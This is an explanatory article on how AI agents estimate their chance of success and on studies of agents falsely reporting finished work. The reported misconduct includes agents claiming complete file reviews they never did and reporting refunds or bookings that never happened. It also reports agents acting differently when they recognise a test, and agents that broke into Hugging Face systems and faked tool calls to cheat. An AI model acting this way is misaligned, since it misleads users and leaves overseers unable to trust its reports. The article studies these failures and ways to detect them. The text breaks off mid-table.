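# How AI agents judge their own success and decide when to stop

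## What does it mean for an agent to judge its own success?

An AI agent works on a task by acting, observing the results, and acting again. A language-model agent might search a code base, edit a file, run a command, read the error message, and edit the file again. It may continue for minutes or hours without anyone approving each step. Robots do the same, using cameras to observe and a gripper to act. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction as input and output movements.

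An agent has to stop at some point, and its work has to be judged. In practice the agent does much of the judging itself, because no person has followed the work closely enough to do it. This requires an estimate of how likely the work is to succeed, which can come from what the agent says about its work, from a second copy of the same model, or from a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. All three require a definition of success.

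### Runs and outcomes

A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, consisting of every action the agent takes and everything it observes in response. The *outcome* is whether the task is done when the run ends, as shown by the state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. That statement is part of the run, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For coding agents, the outcome usually depends on a test suite, in which the failing tests must now pass and the tests that passed before must still pass.

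The check can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a model that found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored this as a failure. A "probability of success" is therefore the probability of passing a particular check. The difference between passing the check and succeeding is small for most coding tasks, but for a research report or design work it may be most of the difficulty in judging success.

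### One bug, three decisions

Suppose a software engineer is thinking of having a coding agent fix an error in a login service. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) follow this case from start to finish, asking the model at each stage to estimate the chance of success.

*Before the run*, the model sees the bug report and can read the code, but cannot change or execute anything. It estimates a 72% chance of success because the error message identifies the problem. The decision at this stage is whether to accept the task or give it to someone else. Wrongly accepting it wastes computing time and the engineer's afternoon.

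Partway through a run, a second copy of the model reads the work so far and estimates a 78% chance of success. The run can then continue or stop. Stopping a run that would have succeeded loses that success, and nobody ever finds out. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this false abort as the critical error for any system that cuts runs short.

*After the agent says it is done*, a copy of the agent reviews the finished patch and estimates a 92% chance that it is correct. Another copy, told to look for bugs, estimates 85%. The engineer can then merge the patch or check it first.

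The patch was wrong, but one failure proves little, since about one in twelve patches rated 92% likely to work should fail if the ratings are accurate. Over 100 tasks, however, the reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches an average 73% chance of working, and only 35% of them worked.

### Success probability

The quantity all these answers aim at is the chance that the run ends in success, given what is known at the moment of asking. Write *h*ₜ for the history after step *t* (the task, the actions so far, the replies so far) and *Y* for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success probability is then

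P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ).

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this quantity as the training target for language-model agents in text games and a simulated web shop. *VLAConf* (2026) defines the same quantity for robot arms, with camera images and joint positions as the history. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) conditions on a coding agent's entire run, after it has finished.

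An agent's success probability can be interpreted as a frequency. If we resumed the agent from the same point a hundred times and 70 of the continuations succeeded, its success probability at that point would be 70%. This probability depends on the agent, including its model and tools, so a stronger agent continuing the same half-finished patch would have a different one.

The kind of uncertainty also changes during the run. Before the start, much of it is about what the agent will do, because the same agent can succeed at a task one time and fail the next. After the run, the patch is already right or wrong, and uncertainty remains only because the estimator can't observe which.

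A good estimate of success may rise or fall within a single run as evidence comes in, but its average over many runs must stay the same. If 35% of runs succeed, a good estimator averages 35% before the start, 35% halfway and 35% at the end (counting runs that finish early at their last value). The individual estimates spread out over time, with more close to 0% and more close to 100%. A monitor whose confidence rises on nearly every run is probably responding to the amount of work done.

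The idea of a model judging its own success is older than AI agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied it on single questions, such as trivia and arithmetic, using two measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has just proposed is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing any answer, that it will answer correctly. The researchers trained models to produce P(IK) using records of which questions the models had got right. The models' estimates were good on familiar kinds of question. On new kinds, the models could still partly tell which questions they would get right, but the probabilities they gave didn't match how often they were right. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document.

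It is less clear whether this was knowledge of *self*, because a model could simply have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability and found each somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's, which is limited evidence for self-knowledge. Kaddour and colleagues apply the idea to whole runs and call it P(IS), for "I succeed". P(IK) corresponds to an estimate made before a run, and P(True) to one made after it. An estimate made partway through is new, because a trivia question has no intermediate stage at which a model could stop.

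### Steps, progress and reports

Whether an agent's latest step was correct is a poor guide to whether its run will succeed. An agent can open the wrong file and lose only a few seconds, or make a flawless edit to the wrong function in a run that may fail. Hathidara adds that long tasks usually allow many valid routes, so "the correct step" often has no clear meaning, and only the eventual outcome can be labeled clearly. Mistakes also differ in whether the agent can undo them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), contrasts opening an incorrect file with sending an email to the wrong person.

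Progress also differs from the chance of success. An agent can finish nine tenths of a job and then find that it lacks permission to do the rest, while another can be at the first step of a task it almost never fails. Experiments can confuse the two, because when successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the step limit, the step number alone predicts the outcome. In Hathidara's recordings from three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output separated steps of successful runs from steps of failing ones better than the trained confidence did in two environments, and somewhat worse in the third. Any claim that an agent foresees its failures must therefore be tested by comparing runs at the same step of the same task, or at the very first steps, where the step number doesn't yet help predict the outcome.

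Whether an agent succeeds is separate from whether its final report is true. An agent may write that it ran the full test suite when it never did, yet its patch may still work. This is an *overclaim*, a false report about a run that succeeded. Another agent may truthfully report that it could not reproduce the bug, which makes its run an honest failure. A run is a *false success* when the agent reports that it finished the task but the environment shows otherwise. Success probability concerns only the environment, so a high value does not mean the report is true.

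### Grading the estimates: 100 runs

To check whether a stated confidence of 92% was right, people collect many runs, each with a stated confidence and a known outcome, and look at the whole set, because nobody can resume a real run a hundred times. For example, four agents could each have the same 50 successes in 100 runs and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
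|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every run | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| B | 90% on half the runs (45 succeed), 10% on the rest (5 succeed) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| C | 50% on every run | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 95% where B says 90%, 85% where B says 10% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, so 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Agent A gives 80% but succeeds 50% of the time, so it is overconfident by 30 points. Agent B is calibrated because 45 of the 50 runs it gives 90% succeed, as do 5 of the 50 it gives 10%. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups runs by similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Absolute differences keep overconfidence and underconfidence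 from cancelling out. If an agent swapped B's two estimates, its average confidence would still match its 50% success rate, but its ECE would be 0.80. ECE also depends on how the runs are grouped, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

Agent C is calibrated, but its confidence gives the engineer no reason to check one patch rather than another. It lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a random success gets higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 50 successes and 50 failures, there are 2,500 pairs to compare. Agent B gives the success higher confidence in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them and ties in 450, so its AUROC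 is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. The treatment of ties matters when agents tend to report round numbers. The formula printed for agent runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence. Applied literally, it would give B 0.81 and would give A and C zero.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Agent A is off by 0.2 on its 50 successes and by 0.8 on its 50 failures, so its score is (50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.34. Agent B is off by 0.1 on 90 runs and by 0.9 on ten, so its score is 0.09. Each score equals 0.25, the score for always stating the true 50% average, plus the squared calibration gap, minus a term for sorting the runs into groups whose actual success rates differ.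 The calibration gap adds 0.3² = 0.09 for A, giving 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, and the sorting term subtracts 0.4² = 0.16 for B, giving 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

An agent also can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its chance of success. If the real chance is *p* and the agent states *c*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *c* = *p*. With a real chance of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 if the agent states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Statisticians call such a scoring rule *proper*, and this property is why the Brier score can be used to train agents as well as grade them.

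Agent D has the worst calibration and Brier score of the four, but it is much more useful than A or C because it sorts the runs exactly as B does. Anyone with a record of past runs can correct D's numbers to match B's by replacing 95% with 90% and 85% with 10%. Such a correction doesn't help A or C, because they give the same number for every run. An engineer who accepts only the half of the runs in which B is confident gets 45 working patches out of 50. A and C provide no way to trade the share of tasks accepted (coverage) for a lower error rate on those tasks (selective risk).

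### From a score to an alarm

To stop bad runs automatically, the engineer still has to pick a threshold. *Conformal calibration* uses past runs to set one that limits how often successful runs are stopped by mistake. Suppose a monitor gives each step a failure score, which need not be a probability. A run's score is the highest of its step scores, since an alarm at any step would stop the run. The engineer sorts the scores of 99 successful runs that the monitor never trained on and sets the alarm to sound above the 90th-lowest. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of setting it off.

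If the new run is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the new score has a 10% chance of exceeding it. This holds for any distribution of the scores and any kind of monitor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general rule: with *n* old runs and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the old score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies this rule with 19 successful runs per task and a 5% rate, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the rule would require a 19th score, which doesn't exist.

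The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that could have been collected. The true rate for any single set will differ, typically falling between 7% and 13%. Ruan and colleagues found that conformal thresholds could miss their target when there were few calibration runs, and switched to a stricter rule that holds with high confidence for the particular set in use.

The bound also covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching only about one failure in ten. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that calibrating on successes alone cannot guarantee that a monitor will detect failures.

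The condition most likely to fail in use is that new runs resemble old ones, because people give agents new tasks. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrated robot monitors on some tasks and tested them on others. Their method uses a related procedure that bounds missed failures as well as false alarms. On unseen tasks, it met its false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of the trials for which it had certified a threshold, compared with 0 to 21% for the comparison methods.

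## How often do agents say they are finished when they are not, and why?

Computing any of these scores requires knowing how each run turned out, but in everyday use people often have only the agent's closing message to go by. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check and fix 80 files. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, although it had opened only 11 of them.

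An agent's closing message can be false about the result (a false success) or about the work (an overclaim). Finding a false success requires knowing the correct end state and comparing the message with the environment. An overclaim can be found even when nobody knows the right answer, by comparing the message with the agent's record of actions, which shows, for example, whether it opened a particular file.

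An agent can run every test it says it ran, report that it is done, and still deliver a broken patch. A false-success rate includes honest mistakes like this. An overclaim rate excludes them, but it doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

### Files the agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents audited the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewed an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decided whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), vetted a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and turned a software team's backlog into a planning brief (519 documents). All the tasks were feasible, and the files for each fit within every commercial model's context window, the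 amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line unique to that file. The line could appear in a search result or be read by a subagent, a helper that does part of the main agent's job. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each final report with the list of unopened files.

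| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Agent claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Agent left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claims complete coverage or doesn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims of complete coverage, at 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, so all of its misleading reports falsely claimed complete coverage.

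The last column of the table shows how this harms the user. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers and a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but their users knew to look further. The comparison is confounded because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were also harder to find.

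Even among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others. Some agents read a defect and still missed it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, then said it had checked the argument line by line. They interpret this as a sign that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and rebuilt it from memory.

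Requiring agents to use subagents, which each have less to read, made incomplete reviews rarer but more likely to be misleading. In a separate experiment, six Claude and GPT models did the five reviews 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Agents claimed outright that the work was complete in 50.3% of incomplete reviews, down from 60.5%, so the increase came from gaps they didn't mention. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

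The researchers warn against treating these rates as typical. They designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, scattering evidence across many files and nested folders, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. How much the agents skipped and how honestly they reported it varied strongly from task to task. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. This shows that the problem occurs outside tests, but not what share of sessions it affects.

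### Refunds that never reached the database

Customer service tasks are easier to check against the environment, because a booking or refund either exists or doesn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, which simulates airline, retail and telecom customer service. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

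| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Advani sorted the failed runs by matching text patterns in the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been cancelled" or "all set" marked a false success. Phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human", and questions such as "shall I proceed?", marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as unclear. In a sample of 200 messages from the two clear groups, human labels agreed with the pattern matching on 91.5%.

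The patterns match wording and do not check whether the agent did what it mentions. If a customer asked for two changes and the agent made only one, a true sentence about that change could count as a false success because the task as a whole failed. Some of the unclear fifth may also be false successes, worded in ways the patterns missed. The rates are good enough to show that the problem is common in two of the domains, but small differences between models mean little. Large differences are probably meaningful, since false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In these runs, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

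In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, so the customer can check the phone when an agent claims to have fixed it. This may be why false successes almost disappeared there, but Advani had only one such domain, with 15 cases, and it also differs from the other two in other ways.

False successes were 36% of all failures on tau2-bench but only about 6% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. A user who gets a "done" message needs to know how many such messages are false. If every successful run on tau2-bench also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. The share was much larger on *BABA-Bench* (2026), a harder test in which agents work through long cases of patient advocacy. Two reviewers labeled the agents' final summaries, and of the 717 that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came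 from runs that had missed required outcomes.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then write "success" or "fail" into a database field. The study therefore didn't need text patterns to identify what the agents claimed. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs analyzed. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and came from the only two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. The 75.8% therefore covers only failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported an outcome, and doesn't measure how often AppWorld agents deceive their users.

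### Why language-model judges miss false successes

A company that cannot check every database might have a second language model read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this on tau2-bench with five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The judges had to tell false successes from real ones under five prompts, including one that removed the agent's closing message, one that kept only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, and one that supplied a checklist. The best result was an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including requirements the agent never saw, but none exceeded 0.64.

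Advani attributes this to judges taking confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges gave transcripts with phrases like "successfully" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than transcripts with admissions of failure. Some of this gap is justified, because every admission in the test came from a run that had failed. Confident wording also can't fully explain the errors, because removing the closing message helped four of the five judges but left all of them close to guessing. They probably also failed to work out from the tool outputs what the database should have contained at the end. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also overrated finished patches.

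Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani counted the words and word pairs in each transcript and trained standard classifiers on these counts, using runs with known outcomes. On tasks absent from the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 and took about a millisecond per transcript, compared with four seconds for a judge. They had an advantage over the judges because they were trained on thousands of labeled runs from the same domains and could learn which wording and tool responses went with false success there. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, it rose to about 0.8.

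The study also reports that when a monitor may flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. At that rate, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The comparison makes the judge look worse than it was, because the two test sets had different shares of false successes. The reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect monitor that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this share, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

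The AppWorld test is a poor measure of the judges, even though its results look more dramatic, with 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. Every run in that test had failed, and Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same rating and scored 0.5. The classifier learned to tell which of the failed agents had written "success", which can be read directly from the database field.

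### Search agents that stop too early

An agent can answer a research question correctly and still have no grounds for saying it is finished. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this illusory completion. They collected 215 questions with at least three independent conditions each, such as one asking for a singer who meets four requirements. A separate model read each run and filled in a ledger for every candidate answer. For each condition, the ledger recorded whether the search results supported it, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent had affirmed it, denied it or never addressed it. The paper calls a final answer underverified if the search results refute any condition or leave it open. Human checkers found the model's verdicts 93% accurate.

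The agents gave underverified answers to between 52% and 95% of the questions. Of the answers from the strongest agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, 56.7% were correct, 52.1% were underverified, and 19.1% were both. This standard is stricter than checking whether the answer is correct, because an agent may know a fact from its training without needing to look it up. A user who wants to rely on such an answer would still have to verify it.

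The ledger shows that, before stopping, some agents asserted without evidence that a condition held. Others overlooked a search result that contradicted it, repeated the same steps until they gave up, or never considered one of the conditions. Stronger agents were not better in every respect. Tongyi DeepResearch left conditions unaddressed less often than a simpler agent built on a 20-billion-parameter model (33% of runs, compared with 55%), but it made assertions without evidence more often (20%, compared with 7%). Ko and colleagues suggest that agents that search for longer consider more of the conditions but don't necessarily settle them.

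Shopping agents behave similarly. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on purchases where the best product was deep in the search results. In all 50 of its failed runs, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought something that met the stated requirements but was not the best choice. On the same benchmark's easier tasks, agents often declared that they had searched enough whether they had succeeded or failed, so users could learn little from the declaration. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning (training in which a model repeats what earns reward) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work suggesting that models may decide when to stop based on superficial cues, such as the number of turns so far.

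Agents seldom stop because they have reached a limit on actions. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs in *BABA-Bench*, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the "finish" command with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit. In almost all of those 744 runs, the agent had done some of the work. *BABA-Bench* attributes incomplete work mainly to agents not finding the route to the remaining outcomes. Many agents may therefore have stopped because they did not know how to continue, though that would not explain why so many of the summaries said the case was complete.

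### What developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing, and some now cover false claims of completion. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic asked models to summarize a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

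In OverclaimBench, the same Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. The two evaluations measure different abilities. A failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, which the agent only has to repeat in its summary. An unopened file leaves no such message, so the agent has to compare the list of files with its own actions to notice the gap. Models may have become much better at reporting failures they have seen while remaining poor at noticing work they never did. If so, a low rate of false claims about failed tests is weak evidence that agents will report long reviews accurately.

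According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 also lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding traffic. Honesty does not improve with every release. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more likely to follow instructions to say things it knows to be false.

Another weakness of companies' own tests is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a reading of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Smyth and colleagues tried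 to limit the problem in OverclaimBench by using neutral, realistic prompts. If models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are higher than those measured in OverclaimBench.

### What causes false reports

The most widely held explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader sees only the agent's report, a convincing claim to have read 80 files scores as high as reading them and takes far less work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has described current agents as seeking apparent success.

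The best evidence that training contributes to false claims of success comes from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues report that the company traced false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could inspect the training process, which outsiders cannot, but this is one company's account of one model, not a controlled experiment. The same paper cites a study in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making the models' answers correspondingly more correct. That study tests the effect of training directly, but not on agents' reports about long runs.

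Another proposed cause is the timing of rewards. Agents often receive a single score at the end of a run, and training reinforces everything they did during the run, including any false statements. Smyth and colleagues point out that this does not favor overclaiming by itself. It does so only if reports that look successful also earn high scores, so it can worsen the problem of weak graders but cannot replace it as an explanation. Nobody has yet isolated its effect on overclaiming.

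Experiments support the idea that training on short tasks makes agents stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained with few steps later quit too soon, even when they had more steps available. This would explain why an agent ends a review after 11 files, but not why it reports having reviewed 80, since an agent can stop early and say so. Allowing more steps per task during training doesn't always fix the problem either. ASearcher, one of the agents Ko and colleagues tested, was trained with a limit of 100 turns, compared with ten for earlier agents, and it gave underverified answers 94.9% of the time.

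Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. Suppose every training task was so easy that agents always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to claim completion would then have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to complete its tasks, and the difference would appear only when real work became long or tedious. This could explain overclaiming, but there is no direct evidence that it does. It also predicts much the same behavior as the weak-grader explanation. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to search the training data for false reports that earned high scores, since the weak-grader explanation requires many of them and goal misgeneralization requires none.

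Both accounts imply that agents should make more false claims on harder tasks, because the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not. The evidence is mixed. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks, according to Smyth and colleagues. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, false successes fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. Agents also fail harder tasks more often, so the total number of false successes may still rise with difficulty. Still, the AppWorld figures suggest that many agents misjudge easy tasks. On the easiest ones, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure.

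Some false reports may therefore come from agents losing track of their work rather than from a learned preference for looking successful. An experiment by Ko and colleagues supports this. Their tool, LiveLedger, shows the agent after every step which conditions the search results have confirmed. For one agent, underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. An agent indifferent to the truth would have little use for such a list. But the effect on Tongyi DeepResearch was tiny, from 52.1% to 51.4%, so poor record-keeping can't be the main problem for every agent.

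Pressure to save money could also make agents do less. In Nolan's article, Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, argues that human graders first taught models to write at length, and that developers then pushed them toward brevity to cut costs, sometimes so far that the models did less than users had asked. After a director at the chipmaker AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Like short training runs, cost pressure explains missing work better than it explains false reports that the work was done.

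### What could make the reports more honest

If graders reward apparent success, developers can change the scoring. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report that looks successful, nothing for a false claim that it catches, and *a* points for an honest admission of failure. If the grader catches false claims with probability *q*, an agent that hasn't done the work can expect 1 − *q* points for claiming success. Admitting failure scores higher only if *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. With ordinary pass-or-fail grading, *a* is zero, so lying has a higher expected score unless the grader catches every false claim. With *a* = 0.3, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims to make admitting failure the better choice. If the grader also deducts a point for every false claim it catches, that threshold falls to 35%.

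Raising *a*, the score for admitting failure, makes trying less worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task and admits failure if it doesn't. When *a* is zero, trying adds 0.2 points to its expected score. When *a* is 0.3, the agent can expect 0.44 points if it tries and 0.3 if it gives up immediately, so trying adds only 0.14. Better detection of false claims and penalties for them don't have this side effect.

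Infeasible tasks are attractive for such training because the grader knows in advance that any claim of success is false. OpenAI trained models on such tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, which Smyth and colleagues report was meant to reduce o3's false claims. The GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't automatically teach a model to admit that it left work unfinished. It doesn't show that the training failed, since nobody knows how these models would have behaved without it.

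Reviewers can check an agent's report against the record of its actions without changing the model. For a file review, a short program can list the files the agent didn't open, as OverclaimBench does, and attach the list to the report. Claims such as "the tests confirm the fix" need more interpretation. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent, copies its transcript unchanged, and builds a graph linking each conclusion to the commands, files and checks behind it. A reviewer can follow the links from the final claim back to the original output.

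Fixed rules produce the system's lowest layer, the copied record. A language model builds the links above it and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the raw record visible and treat the graph as an aid to review. They demonstrated the system on two sessions, one analyzing air-quality data and one adding a function to a software library. They did not measure how many false claims a reviewer would catch with the system or how much time it would save.

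A check of this kind is reliable only if the agent cannot alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

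An outcome test that the agent cannot change goes further, because it can catch honest mistakes as well as false accounts of the work. The low rate of false success in tau2-bench's telecom domain is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The simplest version would reject the "finish" command until the required outcomes exist. In *BABA-Bench*, this would have sent 744 runs back to work, but perhaps without much benefit, since many of those agents had not worked out how to proceed. Ko and colleagues tried something similar by forcing one search agent to continue after it tried to stop. Underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 52.9%, nearly as far as with LiveLedger, but accuracy rose by only 2.2 points and the agent needed about 27 extra turns. Those turns helped it confirm answers that were already right, but seldom led it to a better one. LiveLedger raised accuracy by 11.6 points with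 fewer turns than the agent used alone, probably because it showed the agent what was missing.

Someone also has to write the outcome tests, and they cover only what that person thought of. In the software session that Kim and colleagues recorded, the agent's new function passed its tests before the agent checked how the library handles missing inputs and added a safeguard. If the run had stopped when the tests first passed, an outside check built on those tests would have accepted the function without the safeguard. For a planning brief or a security audit, there may be no test of the result. The list of unopened files is still useful in that case, because the user can see which parts of the work nobody has looked at.

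## Can agents predict their success when asked?

An agent usually ends its run by reporting either success or failure. A user who wants a more precise answer can ask for the probability that it succeeded, which researchers call *verbalized confidence*. This is the easiest estimate to obtain because it requires no training and no access to the model's internal activity. In most tests, the probabilities are too high. How well they distinguish successful runs from failed ones varies far more, from no better than guessing to an AUROC above 0.9.

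### Before, during and after the same run

Kaddour and colleagues collected such estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large fixes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code and its history but could not run anything, including tests. The table shows its average estimate at each stage.

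| Model | Tasks solved | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
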